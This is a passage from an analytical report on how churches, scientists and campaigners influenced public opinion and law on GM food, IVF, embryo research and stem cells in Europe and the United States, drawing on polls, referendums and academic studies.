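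Only 18% of the second group were even somewhat aware of the report, and fewer than half had heard of the academies. The fall in perceived risk was concentrated among people who doubted scientists' credibility. Some people may have heard the reassuring news without knowing its source, just as some Catholics may have absorbed their bishops' views on nuclear arms. But the polls sampled different people and had response rates of 6% to 8%, so chance differences between the samples could also explain a small change.

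### Churches, farmers and consumers on both sides

No church supported GM opponents the way the Catholic Church supported opponents of embryo research. Participants in a 2009 meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists who advise the pope, endorsed GM crops as a help to poor farmers, but the Vatican did not adopt their statement. In *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis wrote that there was no conclusive proof that GM crops harmed human health, worried that they helped concentrate land in fewer hands, and called for a broad public debate.

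Catholics closer to the farms often opposed GM crops more strongly. In the southern Philippines, church leaders joined protests against trials of insect-resistant maize, but the government approved the crop in 2002. In Zambia that year, two Jesuit centres argued against GM maize while the country faced famine, and the government refused it as food aid. The government also feared harm to public health and to farm exports to Europe, so it may have refused the maize even without the Jesuits' arguments.

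The Church of England could exert influence more directly because it owned farmland. Its investment managers refused to allow GM trials on that land, which required no vote in Parliament or change in churchgoers' opinions. Like the dockworkers' contracts, the refusal had no effect beyond what the institution controlled.

Farmers were also split. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm organisation in the United States, supported GM crops and opposed compulsory labels. In France, members of the Confédération Paysanne, a union of small farmers, destroyed GM crops. Consumers Union, the American group that tests products for shoppers, wanted labels. Because institutions with strong claims to public trust were on both sides, people who already had an opinion could usually find an institution that agreed with them.

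### Similar opinion and different law

European and American laws on GM food differ far more than public opinion does. In a 2010 European Union survey, 61% of people disagreed that GM food should be encouraged and 23% agreed. In the United States, Pew found in 2014 that 57% of adults thought GM food generally unsafe, and in another representative survey 64% opposed it. The survey questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

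The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. It then required labels on food with GM ingredients, exempting accidental or unavoidable traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and most have done so. American regulators decided in the 1980s and early 1990s to regulate GM crops under existing laws, and treated most GM food as equivalent to other food. More than 90% of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is now GM.

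Public opinion alone cannot explain this gap, but the amount of attention people paid to GM food may explain part of it. When the first GM soya reached Europe in 1996, British ministers had just admitted, after years of official reassurance, that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people. Supermarkets feared losing customers, and campaigners had a recent reason to tell people not to trust experts. In the United States, farmers had planted the crops widely before most shoppers knew of them, and by then any ban would have threatened the livelihoods of a well-organised group with good access to lawmakers.

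### Votes and labels in California and Vermont

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods. A September poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour and 25% against. A month later the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $46 million, and supporters about $9 million. Opponents' advertisements focused more on higher grocery bills, lawsuits and odd exemptions than on the safety of GM food, so voters could turn against the labels without changing their minds about the food. Support for many ballot measures also falls as the vote approaches and people first hear objections, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the advertising.

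Experts had little to do with the fall in support for compulsory labels. The board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science warned that such labels would mislead and falsely alarm consumers, but only in late October, after most of the fall had happened.

That warning could be tested in Vermont, where the country's first GM labelling law took effect in July 2016. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared the change in opposition to GM food in Vermont after the law took effect with the change in the rest of the United States over the same period. They estimated that the labels had reduced opposition in Vermont by 19% in relative terms (not 19 percentage points), whereas the scientists had predicted an increase.

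One explanation is that labels gave shoppers a choice, and people tend to fear a risk less when they can avoid it. Still, Vermont is a single small state, and anything else that changed there in 2016 could have affected the result. Congress replaced the state's law with a weaker national one within weeks. Some companies had already labeled their products nationwide, so people in other states saw the labels too, which would make the estimate too low.

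### People who oppose GM food whatever the risk

In the survey that found 64% of Americans opposed to GM food, 71% of the opponents, or 45% of everyone interviewed, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. These absolute opponents felt more disgust than other people at the thought of eating it. Telling them that 90% of scientists think the food is safe does not address their objection.

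The experiments partly support this. Opponents responded least in Dixon's experiments, and in the American test of real statements, people who often bought food with a non-GM label found the academies' and laureates' arguments weaker. But it is easy to choose "no matter what" in a survey, and some people who do may only mean that they are very worried. Opposition in Vermont fell by a fifth in a short time, which would be unlikely if nearly half of Americans could not be persuaded, unless almost all of the fall came from milder opponents. In Spain, too, a single message reduced support for a ban.

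To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same absolute opponents for their views on a ban before and after showing them evidence on safety. They might also test whether people who object to GM food because it interferes with nature give more weight to a bishop who finds nothing wrong with it than to a food scientist. No published experiment appears to have compared the two.

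## IVF: public acceptance and the making of embryo law

A church can fail to persuade the public about a technology and still get much of what it wants from lawmakers. Most people accepted IVF quickly although the Catholic Church condemned it, just as public opposition to GM food persisted despite scientists' reassurances. Yet in 2004, a generation after the first IVF birth, Italy passed one of Europe's strictest IVF laws with the support of its bishops.

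### From suspicion to acceptance

In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought fertilising human eggs in a laboratory was against God's will. In August 1978, a few weeks after Louise Brown was born in England, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. Just over half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have children. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the exact change in opinion is unknown. No church or professional body ran a large campaign for IVF in those nine years, so news of a healthy baby probably did more than any institution to change opinion.

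The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,006 American adults in the spring of 2013 and found that about a third considered IVF morally acceptable, 12% considered it morally wrong and 46% said it was not a moral issue, according to *We Have Failed in Our Teaching Mission* (2013), a repost of the findings on the Catholic blog Abyssum. The one-third figure does not show a collapse in acceptance since 1978, because Pew let people answer that IVF was not a moral issue. When Gallup offered only "acceptable" and "wrong" in 2024, 82% chose the first and 10% the second.

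Religious groups differ mainly in how large a majority supports access to IVF. In Pew's April 2024 survey, 70% of adults said access to IVF was a good thing and 8% said it was a bad thing. Nearly two-thirds of Catholics and of white evangelicals called it good, compared with almost eight in ten white Protestants who were not evangelical. Many adults also have a personal connection to fertility treatment. In 2023, 42% told Pew that they had used it or knew someone who had.

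Far fewer people accept the destruction of spare embryos. In the same 2024 Gallup survey, 49% said destroying frozen embryos created through IVF was morally acceptable and 43% said it was wrong. Clinics usually create more embryos than they transfer, so many Americans approve of IVF but disapprove of a routine part of it.

### The Vatican in 1987 and the Southern Baptists in 2024

In 1987 the Vatican's doctrinal office published *Donum Vitae* ("The Gift of Life"), an instruction signed by Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. It stated that every embryo has a right to life, so nobody may discard embryos or experiment on them. It also repeated the Church's objection to separating conception from sex, which rules out IVF even for a married couple who use their own eggs and sperm and lose no embryos. The instruction asked governments to ban embryo experiments, donated eggs and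 sperm, and surrogate motherhood. Christianity Today's *Vatican condemns popular infertility treatments* (2008) reported that the Vatican repeated its condemnation of IVF that year in a document on newer techniques.

No one appears to have interviewed the same Catholics before and after *Donum Vitae*, so its immediate effect is unknown. Any lasting effect on American Catholics must have been small, because in early 2025 more than eight in ten told Pew that the Church should allow couples to use IVF. The instruction also contained little new, since Pope Pius XII had already rejected attempts at laboratory fertilisation in 1956. The campaign group Catholics for Choice (2014) defends Catholics who dissent on IVF with what it calls the principle of reception, the idea that ordinary Catholics share in the development of church teaching. The bishops do not accept that a majority can settle the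 matter.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took longer to address IVF. In June 2024, delegates to its annual meeting passed a resolution affirming every embryo's right to life. They asked members to use only reproductive technologies consistent with that right, "especially in the number of embryos generated". They did not call for a ban on IVF, and the resolution could not bind local churches, which govern themselves.

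Ordinary polls could not detect a response to the resolution. Southern Baptists make up roughly one American in 25, so a survey of 1,000 adults would include about 40 of them. With 40 people in each of two surveys, the standard error of the change between them is

√(0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.11, or 11 points.

A pollster would need to survey thousands of Southern Baptists to detect a shift in opinion of the size that religious messages usually produce, and nobody seems to have done so.

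Evangelical views on abortion suggest that a denomination's position can matter more over a decade than over a month. When the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the Southern Baptist Convention favoured making abortion more available in some circumstances. Among four religious groups surveyed in 1974, evangelicals were the second most liberal on abortion. Evangelical organisations began a sustained campaign in 1979, and by the mid-1980s evangelicals were the most conservative of the four. John Evans and Kathy Hudson call this the best historical example of a religious elite changing its members' views. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because some liberal members may have left and the Republican Party was turning against abortion at the same time. Commonweal reported that Evans later found some anti-abortion groups trying to extend their cause to reproductive technologies.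 Persuading their members to oppose IVF is harder, since many already have friends with IVF children.

### Is opposition only about the embryo?

*Religion and Reproductive Genetics*, by Evans and Hudson, uses a survey of 4,834 American adults from March 2004. The survey asked about three related techniques, but not about IVF itself. The techniques were testing a fetus during pregnancy, testing IVF embryos before choosing which to transfer, and changing a person's genes. For each one, people said whether they approved of five uses, such as avoiding a fatal childhood disease, finding a tissue match for a sick sibling or choosing an intelligent baby. The researchers added up the 15 answers to make a scale of disapproval.

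They then compared people who attended services at least once or twice a month, grouped by religious identity, with people who attended rarely or never. To separate beliefs about embryos from other reasons for opposition, they asked people to rate the moral worth of "a human embryo in a petri dish" from none to maximum, and to say when life begins. If opposition came only from a belief that embryos are sacred, an evangelical and a non-attender who gave the same answers should have approved equally of the technologies.

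The table converts the published results into the share of each religious group that would score above the median for people who rarely attend. It gives this share first in a plain comparison and then after adjustment for views of embryos.

| Regular attenders | Share above the point | Share after adjusting for embryo views |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals | 80% | 76% |
| Fundamentalists | 74% | 69% |
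| Traditionalist Catholics | 68% | 63% |
| Moderate Catholics | 64% | 60% |
| Mainline Protestants | 61% | 60% |
| Liberal Catholics | 60% | 58% |
| Liberal Protestants | 48% | 47% |
| *People who rarely attend* | *50%* | *50%* |

Controlling for views on embryos narrowed the gap between evangelicals and non-attenders from 30 points to 26, and the gap between traditionalist Catholics and non-attenders from 18 points to 13. Liberal Catholics and liberal Protestants were the only groups that did not differ significantly from non-attenders. Adjusting for age, education, sex, region, parenthood and knowledge of the technologies hardly changed the results.

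The adjustment is probably incomplete, because two questions cannot capture everything a person believes about embryos, and whatever they miss remains in the gap between the groups. Beliefs about embryos therefore probably account for a larger share of the opposition than the table implies. That share would have to be far larger to explain all of the evangelical gap.

Evans and Hudson suggest that views about suffering explain another part of the difference. Non-attenders and conservative believers disagreed more about preventing disease than about choosing a baby's sex or intelligence, which most people in both groups dislike. Some Christian theologians hold that suffering can have meaning and that medicine should not always try to eliminate it. But the survey did not ask about suffering, so this explanation is a guess that fits the data. Believers might equally object because they think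 such decisions belong to God, or because they fear new kinds of inequality.

Church members may oppose a new technique even if they care little about embryos, so church leaders have more potential support than their arguments would suggest. But they could lose that support by talking only about embryos. Even in this survey, most people wanted the medical benefits, and 68% approved of embryo tests that would prevent a fatal childhood disease.

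### How a church gains a hand in the law

Countries with similar beliefs have very different embryo laws, and neither the positions of church leaders nor polls of their members explain why. Grzymała-Busse argues in *Weapons of the Meek* that a new or fragile government, fearing it will lose power, needs somebody to urge the public to be patient. It will give institutional access to a church with enough moral authority to do that. A secure government has no reason to give such access and prefers an electoral deal with the church that it can break.

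Ireland and Italy illustrate the difference. Both were more than 90% Catholic in the surveys she used, and over two-thirds of people in each said that religious organisations should not influence politics. The Irish church had identified itself with the struggle for independence from Britain. After 1922 the new state relied on it for legitimacy, a future archbishop of Dublin helped to draft the 1937 constitution, and the church came to run 96% of primary schools. The Italian church had opposed the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century, so it could not easily claim to represent the nation. After the Second World War it campaigned for the Christian Democrats, who governed for nearly five decades. In return they financed Catholic schools and hospitals, but divorce and abortion still became legal, and voters upheld the divorce law in a 1974 referendum and the abortion law in 1981.

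Grzymała-Busse extended the comparison to 29 predominantly Christian democracies. She scored church influence in each country out of 10. For each of five subjects, including stem cells and assisted reproduction, she gave one point if politicians adopted a church's language and another if they adopted its policy. Ireland scored 8, Poland 7, Italy 4 and the United Kingdom 1. Countries that had given a church institutional access scored about 2.2 points higher than others with similar levels of churchgoing, wealth, Catholic population and public demand for church influence (standard error 0.8). Electoral alliances between churches and parties made no detectable difference (−0.1, standard error 0.7).

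These estimates are less solid than the case histories. In a simpler model that included four more countries, the advantage from access fell to 1.3 points and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Access also accounted for only 28% of the association between a church's moral authority and its influence, so authority must work mostly by other routes. And a church that already influences policy may be more likely to win a seat on official committees, which would make access partly a result of influence. Grzymała-Busse replies that churches usually earned their authority decades or centuries before the policies she measured.

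Irish governments avoided legislating on embryos even after judges asked them to in 2009. The church still sat on hospital ethics boards, and medical staff in its hospitals depended on its approval for their jobs. Grzymała-Busse counts this inaction as a success for the church. That scoring is open to question, because clinics in Ireland had offered IVF since the 1980s under the doctors' own professional guidelines, and the lack of a law also left them free to treat patients. Ireland did not pass its first comprehensive law on assisted reproduction until 2024. In Poland, where a joint commission of bishops and officials has met since the communist period, parliament passed an IVF law in 2015 over the bishops' objections.

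### Catholic countries without Catholic laws

A strict church can also end up blocking rules it wants. Fink (2009) treats churches as "societal veto players", borrowing the political science term for someone whose agreement a government needs to change a policy. Churches have no formal vote, but they can make a law too politically damaging to pass. How well they do this depends on how many people they can mobilise, how far their official position is from those of the parties, and how united they are. A united church accepts far fewer laws than a divided one. In a comparative study of stem cell policy, Fink found that the Catholic Church was a stronger veto player than the Protestant churches, but that its strength could have paradoxical effects on the resulting policies.

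In Italy in the 1990s, Catholic members of parliament blocked bills on assisted reproduction because they believed that regulating an immoral practice would amount to approving it. With no law in place, doctors could do more or less what they liked, and in 1994 a woman of 62 gave birth after fertility treatment. Italians inside and outside the church began to ask for rules.

Religion is only one influence on embryo law. Party politics, political institutions, economic interests and culture together account fairly well for differences among the rich democracies. Germany is the exception. Its 1990 Embryo Protection Act was much stricter than those factors would predict, and the memory of Nazi medicine and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity explain it better. *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations* argues that a Catholic population does not predict a strict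 law, citing Spain, which passed a liberal law on assisted reproduction in 1988 and created a stem cell bank in 2004. The Spanish church had been an ally of Francisco Franco's dictatorship and, according to Grzymała-Busse, therefore lost the authority to speak for the nation after his death.

According to *Between Public Opinion and Public Policy* (2021), existing institutions and past decisions also shape embryo research policy, to some extent independently of a country's values, so two countries with similar values can end up with very different policies. For example, a country that had set up a licensing body for IVF in the 1980s could simply extend that body's remit when scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

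Religion may mainly affect when the law changes. Knill (2014) found that Catholic and Protestant countries in Western Europe did not end up with significantly different laws on abortion and same-sex partnerships, though Catholicism may have slowed reform. In *Religious Tides*, Budde, Knill and colleagues describe religious influence on morality laws as an inverse U, strongest in the middle of its range. This shape could arise if every country began with a strict law and ended with a liberal one, and Catholic and Protestant countries differed only in the decades between. A study's findings would then depend on the year chosen, which might help explain the contradictory earlier results that Budde, Knill and colleagues (2018) set out to resolve in *A matter of timing*. None of this work on timing concerns embryos, but Italy's experience after 2004 resembles this pattern.

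### Italy's Law 40

The Italian party system, including the Christian Democrats, collapsed in 1993 and 1994. The bishops stopped supporting any one party and began to lobby individual members of parliament from all parties. This seems to have helped their reputation. As new separatist movements arose, the church defended a united Italy, and the share of Italians with confidence in the church rose from 57% in 1999 to 75% in 2005.

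In February 2004 Italy's Chamber of Deputies approved Law 40 by 277 votes to 222. Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government was in office, but Catholics on the centre left also supported the bill. The law gave legal rights to the embryo and allowed IVF only for infertile opposite-sex couples. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer them all to the womb at once. The law banned donated eggs and sperm, nearly all freezing of embryos and any research that harmed them. Guidelines issued the same year in effect also ruled out genetic testing to select embryos. Many couples went abroad for treatment, often to Spain.

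Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum on repealing the main provisions. Italians voted on four questions on 12 and 13 June 2005. Such a referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of all eligible voters take part, so Cardinal Camillo Ruini, president of the bishops' conference, asked Catholics to stay at home. Pope Benedict XVI, elected that April, publicly backed the bishops.

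Abstaining was a better tactic than voting no. Suppose that of 100 eligible voters, 40 never vote in referendums, 35 want to repeal the law and 25 want to keep it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 60% and repeal wins by 35 to 25. If just 11 of the 25 stay at home, turnout falls to 49%, too low for the result to count, and the law survives. The bishops did not need a majority to agree with them, because people who stayed at home because they had no opinion or found the questions too complicated also lowered turnout.

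About 26% of voters took part. Of those, about 88% voted for repeal on three of the questions and 77% on the question about donated eggs and sperm. The law remained in force.

### Would the referendum have failed anyway?

Church leaders and many of their critics credited the result to the bishops, but Italian referendums on subjects unrelated to the church had been failing for years.

| Year | Main subjects | Turnout |
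|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Television ownership, trade unions | 57% |
| 1997 | Hunting, the journalists' register | 30% |
| 1999 | Electoral system | 49.6% |
| 2000 | Electoral system, dismissal of workers | 32% |
| 2003 | Dismissal of workers, power lines | 26% |
| 2005 | Assisted reproduction | 26% |
| 2009 | Electoral system | 23% |
| 2011 | Water services, nuclear power | 55% |

Turnout in 2005 matched that of 2003, when the bishops had not called for abstention. It was about 8 points below the average of the four previous votes, but that average depends heavily on 1999, when turnout narrowly missed the quorum. Turnout was highest in secular, left-wing regions such as Emilia-Romagna and lowest in the south. Southern Italians also vote less than northerners in other referendums, so this pattern may not reflect the church's influence.

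A rough upper limit on the bishops' effect supports the same doubt. Assume that three in ten Italian voters attended Mass every week, and give the bishops the greatest possible credit by assuming that none of these people voted. Turnout among everyone else was then

0.26 ÷ 0.70 = 37%.

If weekly churchgoers had voted at the same 37% rate as everybody else, national turnout would still have been 13 points short of the 50% quorum. The bishops could have made the difference only if they also kept millions of less observant Italians at home. They may have kept some, since a few prominent politicians, including Francesco Rutelli of the centre left, announced that they would abstain. The bishops also left the repeal campaign without a proper opponent, and a loud contest between yes and no might have drawn in voters who ignored the referendum.

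Italians could still reach the turnout threshold, as they did in 2011. That vote took place three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and Catholic groups were among those campaigning for public control of water. IVF for infertile couples was never likely to attract as much attention. The church's appeal probably made a likely failure almost certain, and it gave the defeat a moral meaning that the 2003 defeat lacked.

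Without a turnout threshold, the church in Italy would have had to do much more. Switzerland had no threshold when it voted in November 2004 on a law allowing research on stem cells from surplus IVF embryos, so opponents needed a majority of the votes cast. About two-thirds of voters accepted the law on a turnout of about 37%, too low for an Italian referendum to be valid. People who rarely or never attended church were more than 15 percentage points more likely than others to support the law, but there were too few regular churchgoers to defeat it. Politicians, by contrast, followed their parties almost entirely.

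Italy both supports and complicates Grzymała-Busse's argument. As she predicts, the church won its one major modern policy success after its party alliance had ended. But it won without institutional access and through a very public campaign, which by her account should have reduced its authority. The 75% confidence figure dates from the year of the referendum, so it cannot show whether the campaign damaged the church's authority afterwards.

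### Judges undo much of the law

The bishops' victory lasted only until couples took their cases to court. Grzymała-Busse points out that churches have less influence over judges than over elected politicians, because judges do not need a church's help to stay in office.

In 2009 the Italian Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the requirement to transfer all the embryos at once, because they prevented doctors from adapting treatment to a woman's health. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a couple who carried cystic fibrosis and wanted to test their embryos. It found Italian law incoherent because the couple could not screen an embryo but could legally abort a fetus with the disease. The Constitutional Court removed the ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014, and in 2015 it opened IVF with embryo testing to fertile couples at risk of passing on serious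 genetic diseases.

Both courts left the ban on embryo research in place, and the Constitutional Court has repeatedly upheld the exclusion of single women and same-sex couples from treatment. The church kept the parts of the law that judges were willing to leave to parliament. But within 11 years it had lost most of the restrictions on married couples who wanted a child, the group the public sympathized with most.

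### How Britain came to allow embryo research

Britain had an established church whose bishops sat in parliament, yet it passed one of the world's most permissive embryo laws. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended that a statutory body license clinics and laboratories, and that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Shortly after that, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

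Opponents of embryo research nearly had it banned before the government acted. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who was by then an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to ban it, which the House of Commons backed by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the debating time, in part by forcing a debate on the date of a by-election. In October 1986 MPs supported a similar bill by 229 to 129, but it had no realistic chance of becoming law.

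Researchers and patients used the delay to organise. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which let them show MPs a working system of control before any law required one. In the same year scientists, doctors, patients and sympathetic MPs founded a campaign called Progress, which brought politicians together with families affected by inherited disease. Some supporters began to call the embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo". Critics objected that supporters had invented the word to make research sound harmless.

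The churches disagreed about embryo research. Roman Catholic leaders opposed it. A Church of England working party published two opposing views of the embryo's status in 1985, and bishops took different sides. John Habgood, the archbishop of York, who had been a physiologist before he became a priest, spoke in the House of Lords in favour of allowing research in the first 14 days. A peer who wanted to follow the Church of England could therefore vote either way.

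In February 1990 the Lords voted for embryo research by 234 to 80. On 19 April the journal Nature published a report of pregnancies from IVF embryos that doctors had tested for sex because the families were at risk of diseases that affect boys. Four days later the Commons voted for research by 364 to 193. Parties gave their members a free vote. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

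| Commons vote | Against embryo research | For embryo research | MPs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | 238 | 66 | 304 |
| October 1986 | 229 | 129 | 358 |
| April 1990 | 193 | 364 | 557 |

The campaign seems to have worked more by bringing in MPs who had previously stayed away than by converting opponents. Over five years, the number voting against research fell by only 45, while the number voting for it rose by 298, though the 1987 general election had also replaced some MPs. Private members' bills such as Powell's come up on Fridays, when many MPs are in their constituencies, so a committed minority can win. The large majority of 1985 was therefore a poor guide to what the whole House thought, just as the 88% for repeal in Italy was a poor guide to the whole electorate, because both results depended on who turned up.

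Besides a consensus about facts, the scientists could offer MPs the promise of treatments, present patients to them, and accept a 14-day legal limit on embryo research, which gave doubtful members a compromise to support. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2022) explains that human embryo research has no international rule and each nation writes its own. But the 14-day limit became a model for several other countries. AICGS (2011), a German-American research institute, notes that religion played a much less visible part in British debates than in American ones, where President George W. Bush gave religious reasons for opposing federal funds for stem cell research on embryos. British debate concentrated on relieving suffering and on economic competitiveness.

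Britain also complicates the theory of institutional access. The seats for 26 bishops in the House of Lords look like the kind of formal representation that Grzymała-Busse describes, yet the United Kingdom scored only 1 out of 10 for church influence. Fink's point about unity explains this better than access alone, because the Church of England had no agreed position to press in the legislature, and the Catholic bishops, who did have a clear position, had no seats there. In 2008, when the government updated the Act, Catholic leaders campaigned hard against research on embryos that combined human and animal material, but MPs rejected a ban by 336 to 176.

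### Alabama's embryo ruling

Courts can also take a law further than the public will accept. On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a nineteenth-century law that lets parents sue over the death of a child. Three couples had sued a clinic after a hospital patient entered the clinic's storage area and dropped their embryos. Alabama is one of the most heavily Baptist states, and its voters had written the rights of "unborn life" into the state constitution in 2018. The chief justice quoted the Bible and Christian theologians in a separate opinion.

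Several IVF providers suspended treatment for fear of lawsuits or prosecution, and patients protested at the state capitol. In less than three weeks, the Republican legislature passed a law protecting clinics and doctors from civil and criminal claims, by 81 votes to 12 in the House and 29 to 1 in the Senate. Legislators did not say whether an embryo was a child, so the court's principle still stood, but the law removed its consequences for patients.

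National Republicans responded similarly. The week the Southern Baptists passed their resolution, all 49 Republicans in the US Senate signed a statement supporting access to IVF, though most voted against a Democratic bill to guarantee it. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his staff to propose ways to make the treatment cheaper.

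## Stem cells: campaigns, opinion and popular votes in the United States

By 1998, when scientists first grew human stem cells from spare IVF embryos, the Catholic bishops had failed to persuade most of their members to oppose IVF. Stem cell research gave the bishops a stronger argument, because it depended on destroying embryos and, unlike IVF, had not yet given any family a healthy child.

### From the 2001 limits to the 2009 reversal

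In 1996 Congress first passed a law barring federal money for research in which scientists destroy embryos. The law left unclear whether the government could fund work on cells that others had already extracted. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that it could, but only for cell lines (colonies that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed. He said there were more than 60, of which about 20 proved usable. The president of the bishops' conference called even this decision morally unacceptable, and supporters of the research soon complained that it was too narrow.

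Congress twice passed a bill to fund research on stem cells from any spare IVF embryo that a couple had donated. Bush vetoed it in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency, and again in June 2007. In March 2009 President Barack Obama lifted the limits by executive order, though he did not extend funding to cells from cloned embryos. Polls had shown more support than opposition since about 2004, but opponents kept the limits for years because they needed only a president who agreed with them and a third of either house to uphold his veto. Senators' votes on the first bill also followed their own policy preferences rather than their constituents'.

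### Two campaigns about suffering

The bishops lobbied Congress throughout. Religion News Service (2005) reported that Cardinal William Keeler, who headed their committee on abortion and related issues, told senators the research was "destructive and morally offensive". The Southern Baptist Convention had condemned it in 1999, and many conservative evangelicals, an important part of Bush's support, were deeply troubled by it, according to Pew Research Center's *John Green Addresses Religious Dynamic in Stem Cell Politics*.

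On the other side, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research brought together patient groups, universities and scientific societies in support of embryonic stem cell research. Famous advocates of the research included the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's. Some Jewish and mainline Protestant groups also supported it, so senators heard religious arguments for both positions.

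Both campaigns promised to prevent suffering. Supporters of the research spoke of scientists racing to find a cure and said it was "pro-life to be pro-research". In June 2008 the bishops voted 191 to 1 for a statement arguing that an ethic that sacrifices an embryo to help a Parkinson's patient could later sacrifice that patient. The statement also recommended adult stem cells as a better way to help the sick. According to *U.S. bishops call stem cell research 'gravely immoral'* (O'Brien, 2008), it was their first document devoted only to stem cells. They released it nearly seven years after Bush's decision, with a DVD and an insert for parish bulletins.

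Churches were better at getting people to act. Nisbet (2006) describes a study he did with Kirby Goidel using a 2003 national survey. The most consistent predictor of whether people donated money, contacted officials or wrote letters about stem cells was whether they had received a request or material at church. Income and education were much weaker predictors. Clergy may have asked people who were already likely to act. In a 2006 survey of 508 people in Wisconsin, religiosity made no difference to participation. Still, a lawmaker who judged opinion by the letters they received could have overestimated opposition to the research.

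### What Catholics told pollsters

Gallup interviewed 998 adults on 10 and 11 July 2001. When it asked whether the government should fund stem cell research, without describing the research, 57% said they did not know enough to answer. After Gallup explained that the research used embryos from clinics and might lead to treatments, 54% of Catholics favoured funding and 39% opposed it. Among practising Catholics, who attended church weekly or nearly so, 38% favoured it and 57% opposed it (Gallup 2001). A little under half of Catholics were practising, so about two-thirds of the others must have favoured funding. The gap of roughly 30 points between practising and other Catholics is about five times its standard error.

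Practising Catholics were also more opposed than churchgoing Protestants. Gallup suggested that the pope's words might explain the difference, but John Paul II's widely reported warning to Bush could not have done so, because he gave it on 23 July, nearly two weeks after the interviews. The Church's older teaching on embryos could have had an effect.

Pew Research Center's *Religion and Stem Cell Research* (2006) reports that the share of Americans who thought it more important to conduct research that might bring cures than to avoid destroying embryos then grew from 43% in March 2002 to 57% in mid-2005. White Catholics were among the groups that changed most. Support among white evangelicals rose only from 26% to 32%, and among conservative Republicans it stayed at about a third. Evangelicals therefore seem to have moved away from their leaders' position less than Catholics moved away from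 their bishops', although evangelicals were also more Republican, which may explain part of the difference.

Gallup's *Catholics Similar to Mainstream on Abortion, Stem Cells*, which pooled three annual surveys with 3,022 adults, found that in 2006–2008 Catholics were about as likely as other Americans to find embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable. Regular churchgoers were less accepting than others, but a slim majority of churchgoing Catholics accepted the research, slightly more than among churchgoing non-Catholics. Church attendance predicted opinion better than being Catholic did. Churchgoing non-Catholics held similar views without hearing Catholic sermons, so the bishops probably caused only part of the gap between practising and other Catholics.

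Catholics for a Free Choice, a group that opposes the bishops on abortion, commissioned a larger poll in June 2004. Of 2,239 Catholic voters, 72% supported the research, as did 56% of those who attended Mass weekly, according to Catholics for Choice's *Catholics Support Stem Cell Research* (2004). The question mentioned cures for Alzheimer's, diabetes and Parkinson's. Pollsters for the bishops' conference stressed the embryo. They told 1,006 adults that "live embryos would be destroyed" and asked about "your federal tax dollars", according to USCCB's *Stem Cell Research Study 2010* (2010).

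| Poll | What the question stressed | People asked | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics for Choice, 2004 | Cures for named diseases | Catholic voters | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, 2005 | Possible cures against the potential life of embryos | All adults | 57% |
| Gallup, 2001 | Spare embryos, possible treatments | All adults | 54% |
| USCCB, 2010 | Destruction of live embryos, taxes | All adults | 38% |

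The polls differ in wording, year and population, but differences in year and population cannot easily explain the bishops' low figure. A year earlier, Pew Research Center had found 54% in favour and 32% against. Many people evidently held both values. In Gallup's 2001 survey, 34% said the research was morally wrong but might be necessary. These people could agree with the bishops that the research was wrong and still support funding it.

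Senators cited polls that supported their own positions. In 2006, Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that 72% of Americans supported stem cell research, while Sam Brownback cited a large majority against all human cloning, according to The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to opponents of the research.

### Values, parties and knowledge

Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, pooled eight national surveys of about 8,000 people in total, conducted from 2002 to 2010. Respondents said how far they favoured medical research using embryonic stem cells and rated two hopeful and two worried statements about science. One of the worried statements was that research pays too little attention to society's moral values. The table converts the published coefficients into percentage-point changes in the chance of favouring the research, for someone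 whose chance would otherwise be about even. Each row compares two people who are alike on everything else the researchers measured.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of favouring research |
|---|---|
| Strongly agrees with both worried statements, against strongly disagrees | −36 points |
| Strongly agrees with both hopeful statements, against strongly disagrees | +33 |
| Would ban all abortions, against would allow some | −26 |
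| Attends church more than once a week, against never | −16 |
| Republican, against Democrat | −12 |
| Catholic, against neither Catholic nor Protestant | −6 |

Nisbet and Markowitz conclude that beliefs about science mattered most. Their comparison favours that conclusion because it is between the two extremes of the scale, where few people are. A more typical difference in worry about science, one standard deviation, is associated with a gap of about 10 points, close to the gap between the parties. Worry that science neglects moral values may also come partly from church, in which case the −6 for Catholics understates the Church's influence.

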